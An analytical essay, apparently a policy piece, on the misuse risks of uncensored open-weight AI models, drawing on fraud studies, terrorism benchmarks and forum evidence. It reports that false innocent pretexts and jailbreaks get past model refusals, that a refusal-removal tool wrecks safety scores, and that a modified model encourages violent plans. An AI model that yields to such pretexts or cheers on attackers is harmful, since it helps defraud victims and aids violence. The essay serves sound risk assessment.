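Giving a false, innocent-sounding reason for the request also made a large difference, raising the score for usable material by an average of 0.86 points across all the models. The most helpful uncensored model averaged 3.26 when given such a reason, so its typical answer was a draft that still needed some work.

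Some answers here also included warnings. When testers asked one uncensored model to invent a backstory for a fake dating profile, it wrote one and advised them to be "authentic and honest". The judge still rated the answer ready to use.

### The terrorism benchmark

The results for terrorism sound much worse. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that around a third of responses in the organisation's 27-model benchmark gave usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search, even though most of the models still had safeguards. To judge this, the organisation had an AI agent run equivalent searches and compared the results with the models' answers.

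The results of the benchmark and the fraud study may be closer than they first appear. In the fraud study, 32.5% of answers scored 3 or higher for information, meaning they went beyond a basic web search. That is about a third, as in the benchmark. Mai and colleagues emphasise how few answers reached 4, while Tech Against Terrorism counts every answer that beats a search. The subjects and grading methods differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the choice of threshold clearly affects how alarming such results look.

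Uncensored models can't account for most of the uplift in the benchmark. Only two of the 27 models had lost their safety tuning. If every model received the same number of requests, those two supplied about 7% of the responses. Even if all of those responses gave uplift, roughly a quarter or more of the ordinary models' responses did too.

The stripped models nevertheless complied far more often, with nearly every request. An attacker using one therefore spends less effort rewording requests and gets help with fewer gaps. Ordinary models already gave uneven protection, refusing about 80% of requests about explosives but a far smaller share in some other weapons categories.

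A larger test in October 2026 covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, including all those modified to remove their refusals. One widely used open-weight model scored 97 out of 100 for safety before modification and about 3 afterwards.

The drop from 97 to 3 is more informative than the share of models that failed, because the pass mark was very strict. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. If a model had a 1% chance of giving such an answer to each of 100 requests on these subjects, it would give at least one, and so fail, 63% of the time. A strict rule is reasonable when a single answer could do great harm, but it puts a model that gives one such answer in the same category as a model that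 never refuses.

Neither test shows what a person could do with the answers. Even if an answer is specific, accurate and better than a web search, the reader may lack the materials, skill or nerve to act on it.

### What offenders actually use

There is much less evidence about real crimes than about test requests. Tech Against Terrorism records terrorist and other violent plots and attacks in which the people involved got practical help from AI. By July 2026 it had counted more than 30 cases involving at least 11 AI tools, and it links them to more than 70 deaths. The published totals don't show how many cases involved an uncensored model, or how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

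At least some offenders used mainstream products. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026) reports that investigators working for the US Congress got feasible attack information from four of the most widely used chatbots despite their safeguards.

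The evidence that terrorists use uncensored models is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack, but people in such chat rooms may boast or make things up. According to The Express Tribune, the October report on 130 models found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, except for one extremist chatbot.

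Forum posts give a better idea of what ordinary cybercriminals want, although the most detailed study, Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, dates from late 2023. It looked at four criminal forums and found a good deal of scepticism. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a similar period. Sophos found only a few attempts to generate malware or attack tools, none of them beyond the experimental stage. Some members found AI more useful for dull programming jobs, such as converting code between languages.

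Members met refusals even there. One tried the demonstration version of a chatbot advertised as having "no censorship or restrictions" and could not get it to write malware. The administrator of the forum where the seller had announced that chatbot installed a different one for members, which ran on an OpenAI model and refused to tell a user how to write malicious code.

Interest has clearly grown since then, but most of the underground posts in BI.ZONE's more recent collection are about getting around the restrictions on public models. People satisfied with uncensored models would have little reason to spend so much effort on jailbreaks. Many offenders may prefer the best models, or the ones they already use for other things.

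However, Lin and colleagues say that criminals increasingly use uncensored models as backends for malicious services. Michigan Public mentions a cybercrime forum user who wanted to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user who recommended the automated tool for removing safeguards.

All of this evidence probably undercounts the use of uncensored models. When someone misuses a hosted chatbot, the provider may notice, close the account and publish a report. When someone runs a model on a private computer, no outside company has a record of its use. Police may find the model if they seize the computer, but only after they have identified a suspect. The many documented cases involving mainstream chatbots therefore show that offenders use them, but are weak evidence of how often offenders use uncensored models.

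### Fraud and routine malware

The argument that uncensored models add little risk is strongest for ordinary fraud. Many of the tasks involved, such as writing a persuasive invoice reminder, a friendly message to a stranger or a translation, look the same whether the user is honest or not, and a mainstream model will usually do them. If a request looks suspicious, the user can lie about its purpose. An offender with access to both kinds of model gains some convenience from the uncensored one, and perhaps some privacy.

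The developer of the removal tool takes a broader version of this view. He told Michigan Public that AI is an information processing and retrieval system like a search engine, and that criminal use follows from models being tools. This fairly describes much ordinary use, but a model can also write a personalised message to each of a thousand victims, which a search engine doesn't do.

The main worry about fraud is that these models could increase its volume. Romance fraud costs the UK £106 million a year, according to police figures cited by Mai and colleagues. If uncensored models increased that by only 1%, the extra loss would be about £1 million a year from this type of fraud in the UK alone. An uncensored model may also suit an automated operation better than a jailbroken commercial one, since no provider can close the account halfway through. It is not known whether fraudsters have increased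 their output this way.

Mainstream models help with much of the programming for routine malware, because security professionals need similar code. They are stricter when a technical request openly states a criminal purpose. In the AISI study, identity theft involved the most technical requests, and models refused nearly all of them when the user admitted wanting to commit a crime. An innocent-sounding reason raised the average score for usable material from 1.17 to 1.89, which is still below the level of generic information.

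Users of an uncensored model don't have to disguise such requests. This probably helps beginners most, since a skilled attacker can break a job into harmless-looking parts. But beginners are also the least able to recognise and repair faulty code. In 2023, Sophos noticed that unskilled forum members often couldn't understand the errors in code a chatbot had written for them. Better models make fewer errors and can correct many of them without help, so this obstacle is probably much smaller now.

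For advanced hacking, the capability gap between uncensored and closed models matters more than a model's willingness to help. Defenders may have closed models that are several months ahead of the best uncensored model available to an attacker. This lead helps only organisations that use the time to repair their systems, and many small companies and public bodies are slow to do so.

### Rare, severe harms

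Attacks that could kill many people need to be assessed differently, because very few people attempt them and one success can be catastrophic. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has historically held extremists back more than a lack of motivation, since planning and carrying out an attack takes special knowledge. On this view, AI is dangerous because it can turn scattered public information into something that a particular person can act on.

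Sceptics accept that models can save terrorists time, but doubt that they change what terrorists are able to do. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin took this view of generative AI in 2026, and argued that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. They also pointed out that terrorists have tended to favour technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get.

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism agrees with most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get, and that a stripped model on a private computer is all three, which is a reason to expect them to use it. This seems right for small models that run on a laptop, but less convincing for the largest ones, which are neither cheap nor simple to run and whose specialist knowledge would be the most dangerous.

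The two sides could agree about how good a model's answers are and still disagree about their effect, partly because they disagree about what stops most would-be attackers. If the main obstacle is understanding the instructions, a model that never refuses and keeps explaining could make a real difference. If it is obtaining materials, practical skill or avoiding arrest, better explanations help less. The main obstacle probably differs between a knife attack, which requires almost no knowledge, and a biological weapon, which requires a great deal of knowledge and practical skill.

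These models may also add to the risk by encouraging users, particularly in attacks that need little expertise. A search engine may return the same facts, but without the encouragement. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told Michigan Public that some modified models have a "bubbly persona" and respond to violent plans with enthusiasm. He worried about the effect on someone with no other social connection.

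Past cases can't show how much these models add to the risk of catastrophic attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which averages ten deaths a year. If uncensored models raised that chance by a tenth, they would add an average of one death a year, but a century would probably still pass without such an attack. The absence of known cases is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for catastrophic attacks than for phishing.

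Uncensored models may also matter for these crimes because no provider can see when someone uses a downloaded model to plan an attack. If a hosted chatbot can be talked into helping, its provider may still notice repeated attempts, suspend the account and alert the police. AISI has warned that open-weight models can let harmful capabilities spread rapidly and irreversibly, though it also calls them "the lifeblood of open research and innovation".
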